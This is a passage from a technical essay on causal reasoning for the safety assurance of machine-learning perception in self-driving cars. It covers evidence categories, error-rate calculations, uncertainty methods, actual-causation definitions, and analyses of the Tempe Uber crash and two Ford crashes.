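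Targeted tests of specific model properties estimate P(E | trigger), the probability of an error when the trigger is present. For example, to find out how often a detector misses children, testers can collect or stage a thousand images of children, even if children appear in very few recordings from the road. The test doesn't measure how often the car meets a child, whether later software corrects a miss, or whether the detector has trouble with something nobody thought to test.

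The same kind of evidence includes how errors are distributed. Software can filter out sporadic false detections more easily than runs of misses, so Burton considers it reasonable to accept some of these false detections in exchange for fewer misses. He also doubts that summary scores based on precision and recall are much use here, because they ignore this difference.

Robustness tests and certificates bound how much an image can change before the output becomes wrong, but they do not show that such changes occur on the road. If most misses happen because parked cars hide pedestrians, robustness to pixel noise is weak evidence of safety. A robust detector can also miss a child in the original image and in every altered copy. Burton requires engineers to argue that each property they measure corresponds to errors that could cause a safety-related failure.

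Some tests examine how the network produces its output. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced it. If the map marks the pavement instead of the pedestrian, engineers have a reason to investigate. But a heat map doesn't measure how often the network is wrong, and Burton treats such methods as support for other evidence.

### Checks during operation and changes to the design

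A car can catch some of the remaining errors while driving. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's errors that the rest of the system detects during operation, and it measures the link from a wrong output to a failure of the ML system. If the detector makes 500 errors in a test and the checks catch 495, coverage is 99%.

Average coverage over all errors can be misleading. Suppose a detector makes 900 false detections and misses 100 pedestrians, and its plausibility checks catch 99% of the false detections but none of the misses. Average coverage is 89%, yet all 100 misses remain. Burton therefore requires a separate coverage figure for each class of error. If a class has no effective check, as may be true of misses, developers have to reduce those errors in the model itself.

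Detecting an error is also different from preventing its consequences. Burton describes the effectiveness of these measures as the share of hazardous errors they mitigate, but his formula uses the share they detect. If a monitor detects a missed pedestrian half a second before impact, the error counts as detected even though the car still hits the pedestrian. The detected share is useful only if detection comes early enough and the car has a safe response, such as slowing down.

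Design-time measures, such as changing the training data, choosing another architecture or restricting the conditions of use, act at the start of the causal chain. A record that developers balanced the training set shows that they took the measure, but not that it worked. To test the link from data to weakness, they can train one group of models on the balanced set and another on the unbalanced set, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each group misses children. They need several models in each group because the results also depend on random starting values.

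In Burton's scheme, developers check design-time measures by comparing the failure rate and model properties before and after applying them. If they change the data, architecture and training method together, this comparison can show that the new model is better but not which change helped.

| Causal link | Evidence that tests it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or architecture → weakness | Comparison of models trained with and without a change | How much the weakness matters on the road |
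| Conditions of use → trigger | Records of how often the trigger occurs | Triggers nobody has listed |
| Weakness and trigger → error | Tests of model properties with the trigger present | How often the trigger occurs |
| Error → failure of the ML system | Diagnostic coverage for each class of error | Errors unlike those in the test |
| System failure → unsafe behaviour and harm | Error injection, simulation and track tests | How often the failure occurs |
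| Whole path from input to ML system output | Measured failure rate | Which link is responsible |

Burton's four categories of evidence do not cover every row. The frequency of triggers enters only through P(i), which is unknown, and the last step to harm lies outside the ML system. So an engineer could collect excellent evidence in all four categories and still have no estimate of how many people the car would injure.

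### Combining the evidence

Burton joins the evidence in one formula. For each relevant property k, E_k is the test result and VT_k its target value, called a validation target. OT_k is the measured diagnostic coverage for the corresponding errors, and DC_k is the coverage required. Then

(E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k, for every k) ⇒_ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

The label "ind" marks the implication as inductive, which means the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. All the tests can meet their targets and the system can still fail too often, because the tests cover only a sample of inputs and a chosen list of properties.

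The formula also has no rule for choosing its target thresholds. Burton leaves their values to the requirements of the application and the nature of each property. Engineers need to know how the links combine to derive a target for diagnostic coverage from an acceptance criterion, and they can use the causal graph for this.

### A failure rate split into three links

Suppose a trigger, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, is present in 2% of encounters. The detector makes an error in 5% of those, and the checks detect 99% of the errors in time. If nothing else causes failures, the failure rate is

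0.02 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.00001

or one in 100,000 encounters. Each factor comes from a different kind of evidence: records of traffic, tests with half-hidden pedestrians, and a measurement of diagnostic coverage.

Engineers can use the same product to set targets. To keep the failure rate at one in 100,000, the error rate times the share of undetected errors must not exceed 0.0005. If retraining lowers the error rate from 5% to 1%, the checks need to detect only 95% of errors instead of 99%.

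Testers who observe only complete encounters measure just the product of the link probabilities. Suppose the car moves to a district with narrower streets, where the trigger is five times as common. An engineer who has measured the links can raise the trigger's probability from 0.02 to 0.10 and predict five failures per 100,000 encounters. The end-to-end result alone does not support this prediction. If half-hidden pedestrians caused only half of the original failures and the rest had unrelated causes, the same overall rate would rise to about three per 100,000. To choose between these forecasts, testers would need to know the trigger's share of the failures, which requires examining the individual links.

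The prediction of five also depends on the other links staying the same. In narrower streets, parked cars may hide more of each pedestrian and also block the radar that checks the camera's output. If diagnostic coverage falls from 99% to 95%, the failure rate becomes

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025

or 25 per 100,000. For the product to be correct even before the move, testers must have measured the 99% on errors that occurred with half-hidden pedestrians. Coverage measured on a mixture of errors could be higher or lower.

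Meeting every target does not protect against an omitted trigger. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person in a costume whom the detector always misses, and the checks never catch the error. This adds ten failures per 100,000 encounters, which raises the total to eleven times the calculated rate even though all three measurements were correct.

Measuring the links separately can also reduce the amount of testing, but by less than multiplying their small probabilities suggests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, end-to-end testers need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the checks detect at least 99% of errors, testers need the checks to detect 299 errors in a row. If errors occur in 5% of encounters with the trigger, this takes about 6,000 such encounters. Staging the trigger therefore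 reduces the number of encounters fiftyfold, whereas waiting for it in ordinary traffic would still take about 300,000.

Injecting errors would reduce the work further, to 299 injections. But an artificial error may be easier to detect than a real one. For example, a check might catch a pedestrian vanishing between two frames but miss one the detector never found.

### How far a test car would have to drive

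Driving a car until it has shown a low enough collision rate is the most direct test of the whole chain. It includes the brakes and the behaviour of other drivers, and it needs no list of triggers, but it requires driving a very long distance.

Suppose the acceptance criterion is at most one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. If a car has one collision every D kilometres on average, and collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−n/D). For a collision-free drive to support the criterion with 95% confidence, a car that only just misses it must have no more than a 5% chance of completing the drive without a collision. This requires

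n = D · ln 20 ≈ 3 × 3.85 million ≈ 11.6 million kilometres

At an average of 50 km/h, one car would have to drive day and night for 26 years, and a fleet of 100 for about three months. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18 million kilometres.

A test that requires zero collisions also rejects many cars that are safer than required. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of driving 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one time in four.

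A test drive's result applies to the roads, weather and software of the test, so developers may have to repeat the drive after retraining the detector. If they measure each causal link separately, they may have less to repeat, because retraining does not change how often pedestrians step out from behind parked cars. They still have to measure the new model's error rate and its diagnostic coverage, because it may make different kinds of errors.

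Long test drives are still a useful check on the rest of the argument. If the links predict one failure per 100,000 encounters and the fleet records ten, something in the graph or the measurements is wrong. A collision can also reveal a trigger missing from the list, which no test of the listed triggers would expose.

### Doubts about the test data

Each of these calculations assumes that the test results are correct and relevant. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) separates doubts about an argument's context, evidence and inferences. For example, the car may encounter conditions that the assumptions exclude, the labels in the test set may be wrong, or a high score on small images may not support a conclusion about braking. A confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty due to a small sample, but not for mislabelled images or a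 sample from the wrong country. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the interval without fixing either problem.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, include some of these doubts in the numbers using subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs. They represent a test result as three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
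disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The example is a network trained to recognise German traffic signs. It has to find construction signs so that a motorway autopilot can hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall (the share of the signs present that it finds) of 98%. These counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They also give a 95% interval for the true recall of 95.6% to 99.1%.

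Herd and Burton account for doubt about the measurement by assigning the measurement a level of trust t. They multiply belief and disbelief by t and add the amount removed to uncertainty. They apply this first to the network's calibration (how well its confidence scores match its accuracy) and then to how many of the specified combinations of conditions the dataset covers.

| Doubts included | Lower end of the 95% interval for recall |
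|---|---|
| Sample size | 95.6% |
| Sample size and calibration | 94% |
| The same, with 99% of combinations covered | 91% |
| The same, with 90% of combinations covered | 70% |

Herd and Burton conclude that engineers should assume a recall of at most 94%. Their discount for calibration is questionable. They argue that poor calibration can lead to misclassified signs and so bias the recall, but the ten misses already include any sign that the network misclassified. Calculating the calibration error from the same 480 images and subtracting it counts some of the evidence twice. The discount for coverage is better justified, because the test results contain no information about untested combinations.

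*Uncertainty-aware evaluation of quantitative ML safety requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) also uses subjective logic to evaluate a component's safety requirements from quantitative evidence. Subjective logic reduces its three numbers (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) to a single expected value by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. This share, called the base rate, is usually 0.5, so half of the uncertainty counts as misses.

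A small allowance for doubt about the test data can greatly increase the number of misses expected from a good detector. Suppose a detector's measured recall in a large test is 99.5% and the target is 99%. If engineers move 1.5% of the total into uncertainty to allow for label errors and unrepresentative data, the discounting rule above lowers the expected recall to 98.76%, which is below the target. Expected misses rise from 5 to 12.4 per 1,000 objects, about two and a half times as many. If the doubts are justified, an engineer who puts the measured recall into the three-link product will underestimate the failure rate by the same factor. However, the rule's base rate of 0.5 is chosen by convention rather than measured. Mislabelled images could also make a detector look worse than it is, if it found a pedestrian whom the person labelling the image had overlooked.

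In large tests, judgement determines most of the stated uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the researchers add more by hand because they know little about the dataset's quality. This addition is explicit, and other engineers can challenge it, but it comes from the researchers' judgement rather than the test.

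Doubts about the assumptions can matter more than doubts about the test. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the safety contract into cases where the assumptions hold and cases where they do not:

P(G) = P(A) · P(G | A) + P(not A) · P(G | not A)

The example assumes that the camera works properly and that the weather is within the specified range. The engineers have not measured whether these assumptions hold, but judge it "very likely" with high confidence, which translates into an expected probability of 91.1%. When the assumptions hold, the network meets its guarantee 97.9% of the time, based on 500 recognised signs and ten misses. Nobody knows how the system performs when the assumptions fail.

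Herd and colleagues calculate an expected success rate of 98%, with a lower bound of 89.6%. The expected value is surprisingly high for an argument with such a large gap. It matches the result of assuming that the system performs about as well when the assumptions fail as when they hold. Assuming a neutral 50% success rate when they fail gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 93.6%, and assuming that the system always fails in those cases gives 89.2%. Engineers who report only the expected value would hide the choice between these assumptions. They could narrow the gap by showing that the car detects a faulty camera or excluded weather and switches the function off.

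Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check whether the calculated distributions match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the method is more useful for finding the weakest evidence in an argument than for certifying a failure rate.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also divides the evidence for an assurance argument into categories, and it treats the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments separately. Its August 2024 draft includes an example argument in which engineers justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. Burton and Herd's 2023 paper divides doubts into the same three kinds.

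The specification does not set out how much evidence is enough. Slides from Critical Systems Labs, a safety-engineering company, quote the specification's explanation that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible. Each project has to build its own argument.

The requirements, as Hawkins restates them, nevertheless cover most of the causal chain. Developers must analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to violations of the safety requirements. They must test AI components both on their own and after integration, and argue that their design and architectural measures are effective. Finally, they must confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements inside the surrounding system. These requirements are organised by the stage at which developers produce evidence, whereas Burton's categories are organised by what the evidence shows, so one stage can yield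 several kinds of evidence. Component testing, for example, can include measuring an overall failure rate and testing robustness.

Hawkins's worked example for the British standards body BSI is a stop-sign detector. Engineers of the whole vehicle start with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this number, the camera's frame rate and the stopping distance, they derive requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A third requirement limits false detections.

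The developers then replace all three requirements with one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises missed detections, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes around objects. A detector that found only 90% of the signs but never reported a false one could reach 0.90 and still violate the 95% requirement. Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements and describes how to do so for the sign's position. For missed detections, also reporting the miss rate would be simpler.

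The evidence for the first causal link is mainly records about the data. The developers collected about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads, but the car was meant for the United Kingdom. They removed signs that do not exist in the United Kingdom, but this did not add any British signs that were missing. They trained the people who labelled the images and checked a random sample of the labels. To balance the classes, they merged several rare wildlife warnings into one and discarded surplus speed-limit signs.

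They also wanted images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels they listed allow 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. Even one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take about 74,000 images, more than they had collected. They found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. These steps are reasonable, but the example doesn't compare the detector with a model trained without them, so it doesn't show how much the steps reduced the detector's errors.

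Evidence for the link from trigger to error is stronger. People who had not developed the model assembled the verification images and added difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The developers also added artificial haze in increasing steps, and the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The stated aim was to show that the detector recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test doesn't establish this, because it includes no human drivers and no real fog. To use the result in a causal model, engineers would also need to know what density of fog corresponds to 0.5 and how often the car would meet denser fog. They can't get that frequency from the verification set, because the team deliberately included more difficult images than a car would normally encounter.

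The later links have even less evidence. Software can reject unusable images, and an object database combines the detector's results with other information, but the example gives no diagnostic coverage for either and reports no test of the complete vehicle. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would repeat, and he suggests that the results might lead them to let the system operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to measure the fog, and the developers would need evidence of how often it measures incorrectly.

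## Tracing a single accident to its causes

Test results like those for the stop-sign detector describe what tends to happen, but after an accident, investigators need to know what caused that one event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes claims about type causality, such as "darkness makes detectors miss pedestrians," from claims about actual causality, such as "darkness made this detector miss this pedestrian."

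Good evidence that a factor causes errors in general may not show that it caused a particular error. In the earlier example with dim roads, darkness accounted for 160 of the 200 misses in dim light. The miss rates don't show whether a particular person was among those 160 or among the 40 the detector would have missed anyway.

### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test in a causal graph, an engineer starts from the values in the actual accident, changes one of them, and works out what would have followed.

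The but-for test fails when two errors are each sufficient for the crash. Suppose a car brakes only if both its camera and its radar report an object, and both miss a pedestrian. Let A = 1 if the camera misses her, R = 1 if the radar misses her, and C = 1 if the car hits her. The graph is A → C ← R, with C = max(A, R). Correcting either sensor alone would not prevent the crash, because the other would still miss her. By the but-for test, neither miss caused the crash, although nothing else went wrong.

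The but-for test also fails when another component would have failed anyway. Suppose the camera fails to detect the pedestrian, and the car's brakes are also broken. The car would have hit her even if the camera had detected her, so the missed detection is not a but-for cause. Yet the brakes never received a command, so their defect played no part in this crash.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

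Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and revised it in 2005. In Halpern's simpler version of 2015, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. the event and the outcome both happened,
2. changing the event would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables W at the values w that they actually had, and
3. the event contains nothing superfluous.

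In intervention notation, the second condition is that the outcome does not occur under do(X = x′, W = w) for some value x′ other than x. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

In the camera and radar example, changing A alone does not prevent the crash, even with R held at its actual value of 1. Changing both A and R does prevent it, so the two misses together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, engineers could also set R to 0, a value it did not have, so each miss counted as a cause by itself.

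The case of the broken brakes needs a fourth variable, because with only the miss, the defect and the crash, its graph is the same as the one for the camera and radar. Let F = 1 if the brakes fail to respond to a command. In the actual crash F = 0, because the car sent no command. If we hold F at 0 and suppose the camera detects the pedestrian, the car stops, so the miss is a cause. If we instead suppose the brakes work but the camera still misses her, the crash still happens, so the defect is not a cause. A mechanic should still repair the brakes, because the defect could cause a later crash.

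The verdict therefore depends on the definition of causation as well as on which variables the engineer includes. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on the Halpern-Pearl definitions, and compares twelve formal definitions of its own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. But he proves that all three Halpern-Pearl versions classify any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause. Investigators can therefore start with that test and turn to the more disputed definitions when no event passes it.

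### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, approached at 72 km/h and hit her at 63 km/h. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

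The car did not overlook the woman. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane by turns |
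| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

This is an error sequence like those described earlier, but the errors are wrong labels instead of misses. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

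The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid doing so for false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

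Three chains of events led to the impact:

- changing labels → discarded motion history → wrong predicted path → late recognition → no hard braking
- one operator and few video checks → operator watching her phone → no braking by the operator
- Volvo's own emergency braking switched off → no backup braking

The car hit her at 63 km/h because none of the three chains ended in hard braking. It had slowed from 72 km/h mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. Uber's practices were a common cause of all three chains, so the chains were not independent. The company had programmed the delay, switched off Volvo's system during automated driving, and reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier.

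### Changing one node at a time

For each node, an investigator can ask whether a change there would have prevented the crash. The evidence varies greatly in strength.

| Change | Crash prevented? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Yes, in simulation | Uber's re-run of the encounter |
| Motion history kept, nothing else changed | Unknown | No separate test |
| One-second delay removed, nothing else changed | Probably not | The system's own braking rules |
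| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Probably | Simulation and a track test |
| Attentive operator | Probably | Sight lines and braking tests |
| Second operator or regular video checks | Possibly | Records of other operators, research on monitoring |

Uber re-ran the encounter with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. By then, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's motion history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the earlier delay. The re-run therefore supports the claim that the old software as a whole was a but-for cause, but it does not isolate the effect of any one change.

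Keeping the history might not have been enough. The label briefly stayed the same at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and the software then used the little history it had. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would. A longer history might have corrected this prediction, but nobody has shown that it would.

The braking rules resemble the example with the camera and the radar. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², above Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Without the delay, the system would have calculated that it could not prevent the collision and would again have slowed the car only gently. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact,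 the car would have braked hard for only the last 0.2 seconds.

If both rules had been removed, the car would have hit her at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63, even with Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. With the more abrupt braking that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The two rules together were thus a cause of the high impact speed, but neither passes the but-for test alone, so an engineer who tested them one at a time might have kept both.

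The evidence about Volvo's system is better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed, and emergency braking prevented the collision in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at under 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber would have had to make other changes to leave the system on, because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Uber solved that problem after the crash.

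The NTSB calculated how much time an attentive operator would have had to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the woman about 74 metres ahead and nothing blocking the view. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. In a test at the site, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 8 km/h and looking for a pedestrian, so that distance is an upper estimate, but the operator didn't need to see nearly that far.

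The effect of company practices is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the operator would have done that evening with a colleague beside her. In the previous months Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked the videos, so more checks would probably have caught others. The NTSB also cites research consistently showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. These findings are good evidence that Uber's practices made distraction more likely, but weaker evidence that a second person or a video check would have prevented this particular lapse.

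The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The but-for test does not rank causes this way. The evidence that Volvo's braking would have prevented the crash is about as strong as the evidence that an attentive operator would have. Putting the operator first requires a further judgement, such as that watching the road was the operator's job. Halpern likewise adds judgements about what is normal when his definition alone gives implausible answers.

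### Two crashes with less data

The Tempe investigation was unusually informative because Uber had recorded every label and predicted path. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 for which investigators had much less data. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself under a driver's supervision when it hit a stationary vehicle at night at nearly 120 km/h. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked, and three people died in the two crashes.

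In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored the perception data saved nothing, possibly because it lost power. Other records show that emergency braking was switched on but never activated. Investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the stopped vehicle or, if they had, with what confidence.

In Philadelphia the module saved data from the two seconds before the impact. It first recorded a moving vehicle, probably one that was swerving out of the lane, then recorded no vehicle for about a second. It recorded a stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead, only 0.4 seconds before the impact. The system's confidence in this detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The module stores data only on the vehicle directly ahead, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the stopped car earlier and the system had treated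 it as something else. They also could not determine when the swerving vehicle had changed lanes, so they did not know how long the stopped car had been in view.

Such cars usually use learned components to interpret camera images, but these records cannot establish whether one of those components made the error or whether earlier detection would have prevented the crash. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule to avoid false alarms, and Uber chose its delay for the same reason. Earlier detection would have helped only if it had also raised the separate emergency braking system's confidence enough to trigger braking.

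The effect of a lower speed is easier to assess. If the driver in Philadelphia had been travelling at the posted limit of 72 km/h, she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about 5, and the cruise-control rule would not have applied. The NTSB concluded that the collision-avoidance systems would then have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

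The NTSB recommended that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record, among other things, whether each system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave, and any faults. These records would help investigators establish which chain failed. To find the error within a chain, they would also need the detections, labels and predicted paths that they had for the Tempe crash.

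### From one accident to a rate

A single accident is enough to prove that a path from error to harm exists. The death in Tempe showed that changing labels can lead to harm, because the operator does not always take over.

Tracing a single accident provides very little information about how often the same causal path leads to harm. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. This range assumes that all the trips were alike, but Uber had changed the crew during that period. It also assumes that the number of trips was fixed in advance, but the crash itself ended the count, which makes the rate look higher than it was.

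To estimate the rate, engineers need data from the cases that ended well. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Engineers could use the stored data from those encounters to measure how often the labels kept changing, how often the car failed to brake, and how often the operator had to take over. Multiplying these frequencies, as in the earlier example with half-hidden pedestrians, can give a better estimate than the single death.

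### Replaying accidents and searching for root causes

Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash replaced a whole software version. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Use in Autonomous Embodied Systems* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) presents a simulated driving system that allows much finer changes. Every module, from the planner to the steering and the forces in a collision, is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its direct causes and at most one outside influence. An investigator can infer the outside influences from the record of a crash, change one variable, and recalculate everything that depends on it. Howard and Kunze use this method to determine which vehicle was culpable in a hypothetical collision between several vehicles.

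With such a model of the Tempe car, an investigator could keep the woman's motion history without changing the braking rules. But Howard and Kunze's modules do not include a camera or a detector, and a neural network would be harder to represent in this form than a steering mechanism. A replay also requires assumptions about how people would have reacted. The woman looked towards the car about a second before the impact, and she might have moved differently if the car had been braking.

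Other researchers automate the search for a cause by comparing data from before and after a system begins to fail. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the root causes as the variables whose mechanisms have changed. Engineers can test each mechanism separately if the data include every common cause, but if one is missing, several sets of root causes may fit the same data.

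The earlier example with weather and luminance illustrates the difficulty. Suppose nobody records the weather, and a software fault begins to set image luminance at random. The detector's miss rate at high luminance rises from 4.8% to 5.85%, because bright images no longer come mainly from sunny days. The detector has not changed, but the data are equally consistent with a change in the detector, so they can't show whether the fault affected luminance alone or both luminance and the detector.

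Rahman and colleagues train neural networks to imitate the system before and after the failure, allowing only some mechanisms to change. If the networks cannot reproduce the data unless a certain mechanism changes, that mechanism must be a root cause. On data from two online shopping test applications, the method's first choice was correct 88% and 78% of the time, compared with 75% and 71% for the best alternative. In a physical test rig where the true root cause was hidden, it found the exact set of causes in 85% of cases, compared with 73%.

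The method needs many observations from after the failure began. An online shop can collect these in minutes, but a fatal crash provides only one. Carmakers could still use such a method when misses or hard braking become more common across a fleet, and then check whether the mechanism it identifies also explains an individual crash.

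## Assumptions that causal graphs make and where they fail

Crash replays, forecasts of error rates, and comparisons of safety measures give correct answers only if the causal graph behind them is correct. An engineer who relies on a graph assumes that it includes the relevant variables, that it needs no loops, that one mechanism can change without altering the others, that data can supply the probabilities, and that the important causes are technical. Each of these assumptions holds for some systems and fails for others.

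### Variables nobody listed

Suppose a graph for a pedestrian detector has a node for the type of object, with the values pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so a rider on a horse has a probability of zero. More data on the listed types would not change this. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

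Engineers can add the value "other" and estimate its probability with the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of objects recorded. If testers record 100,000 objects and 20 types turn up exactly once, the chance that the next object belongs to a new type is about two in 10,000. A detector that missed all such objects would miss about two in every 10,000 objects for this reason alone. That is slightly more than the 1.86 per 10,000 that Gansch and colleagues calculated for all causes in their two-sensor network. The estimate applies only to roads like those in the sample, and engineers can't use it to predict what the new objects will be.

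Leaving out a condition can do as much damage as leaving out an object. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Siemens on a neural network that detects electric arcs in direct-current switching gear. The network reads the current in windows of 160 measurements, each window lasting a hundredth of a second, and reports whether an arc is present. The original training data came from a test bench with a plain resistor. In workshops, Siemens experts drew a graph in which the load (the equipment connected to the circuit) affects both the current and the chance of an arc, which makes it a common cause that the training data left out.

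The device cannot measure the load during operation, so the researchers used the frequency spectrum of the current as a proxy. They trained networks with and without varying loads, and with and without the spectrum, ten times each. They then tested them on a circuit with a kind of load that was absent from the training data. With both changes, the network detected many more arcs, but its accuracy on arc-free windows fell from 93% to 89%. Heyn and colleagues put the gain in detected arcs at about three times this loss. The spectrum improved only the networks trained with varying loads, as one would expect from the graph, because a proxy for the load is useless if the load doesn't vary during training.

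At a hundred windows a second, the improved network would raise about 11 false alarms a second in a healthy circuit, compared with 7 before, so a real device would have to combine many windows before cutting the power. The reported precision of 96% (the share of alarms that are correct) does not show how reliable alarms would be in a working circuit, where arcs are rare. At that rate of false alarms, the network could reach 96% precision only if most of the test samples contained arcs, although the paper gives the opposite ratio.

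Heyn and colleagues accept that the experts may have missed other common causes. Algorithms can use data to suggest missing arrows, but several graphs usually fit the same data. Engineers can also calculate how strong an unknown variable's effects would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This can reassure them even if they can't identify the variable.

### Decisions that change later data

Causal graphs have no loops because a variable cannot cause itself at a given moment. But over time, a car's decisions affect the situations it later meets. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car turning left across traffic, where waiting, creeping forward or accelerating changes what other drivers do and how much the car can see. A slightly assertive merge may make drivers further back brake one after another, even if it causes no collision.

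Decisions can also affect the data for the next version of the system. Suppose a fleet's routing software avoids dark streets because the detector performs badly there. The fleet then records fewer dark images, and each retrained detector does a little worse in the dark. With invented numbers:

| Software release | Encounters in the dark | Misses in the dark | Misses in bright light | Overall miss rate |
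|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Second | 5% | 24% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Third | 2.5% | 28% | 4% | 4.6% |

The overall rate improves with every release even though the detector gets worse. If road closures sent the fleet back to its original mix of streets, the third release would miss 6.4%. Yu (2026) likewise warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that errors can persist through updates.

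The usual reply is to unroll the graph over time, with separate nodes for each period. If M₂ is the model trained on data from the first period, the arrows are L₁ → E₁ → L₂ → E₂ and L₁ → M₂ → E₂. No arrow points back in time, so the graph has no loop. Jha and colleagues unrolled their graph this way in their fault-injection study, drawing arrows from each moment of a drive to the next.

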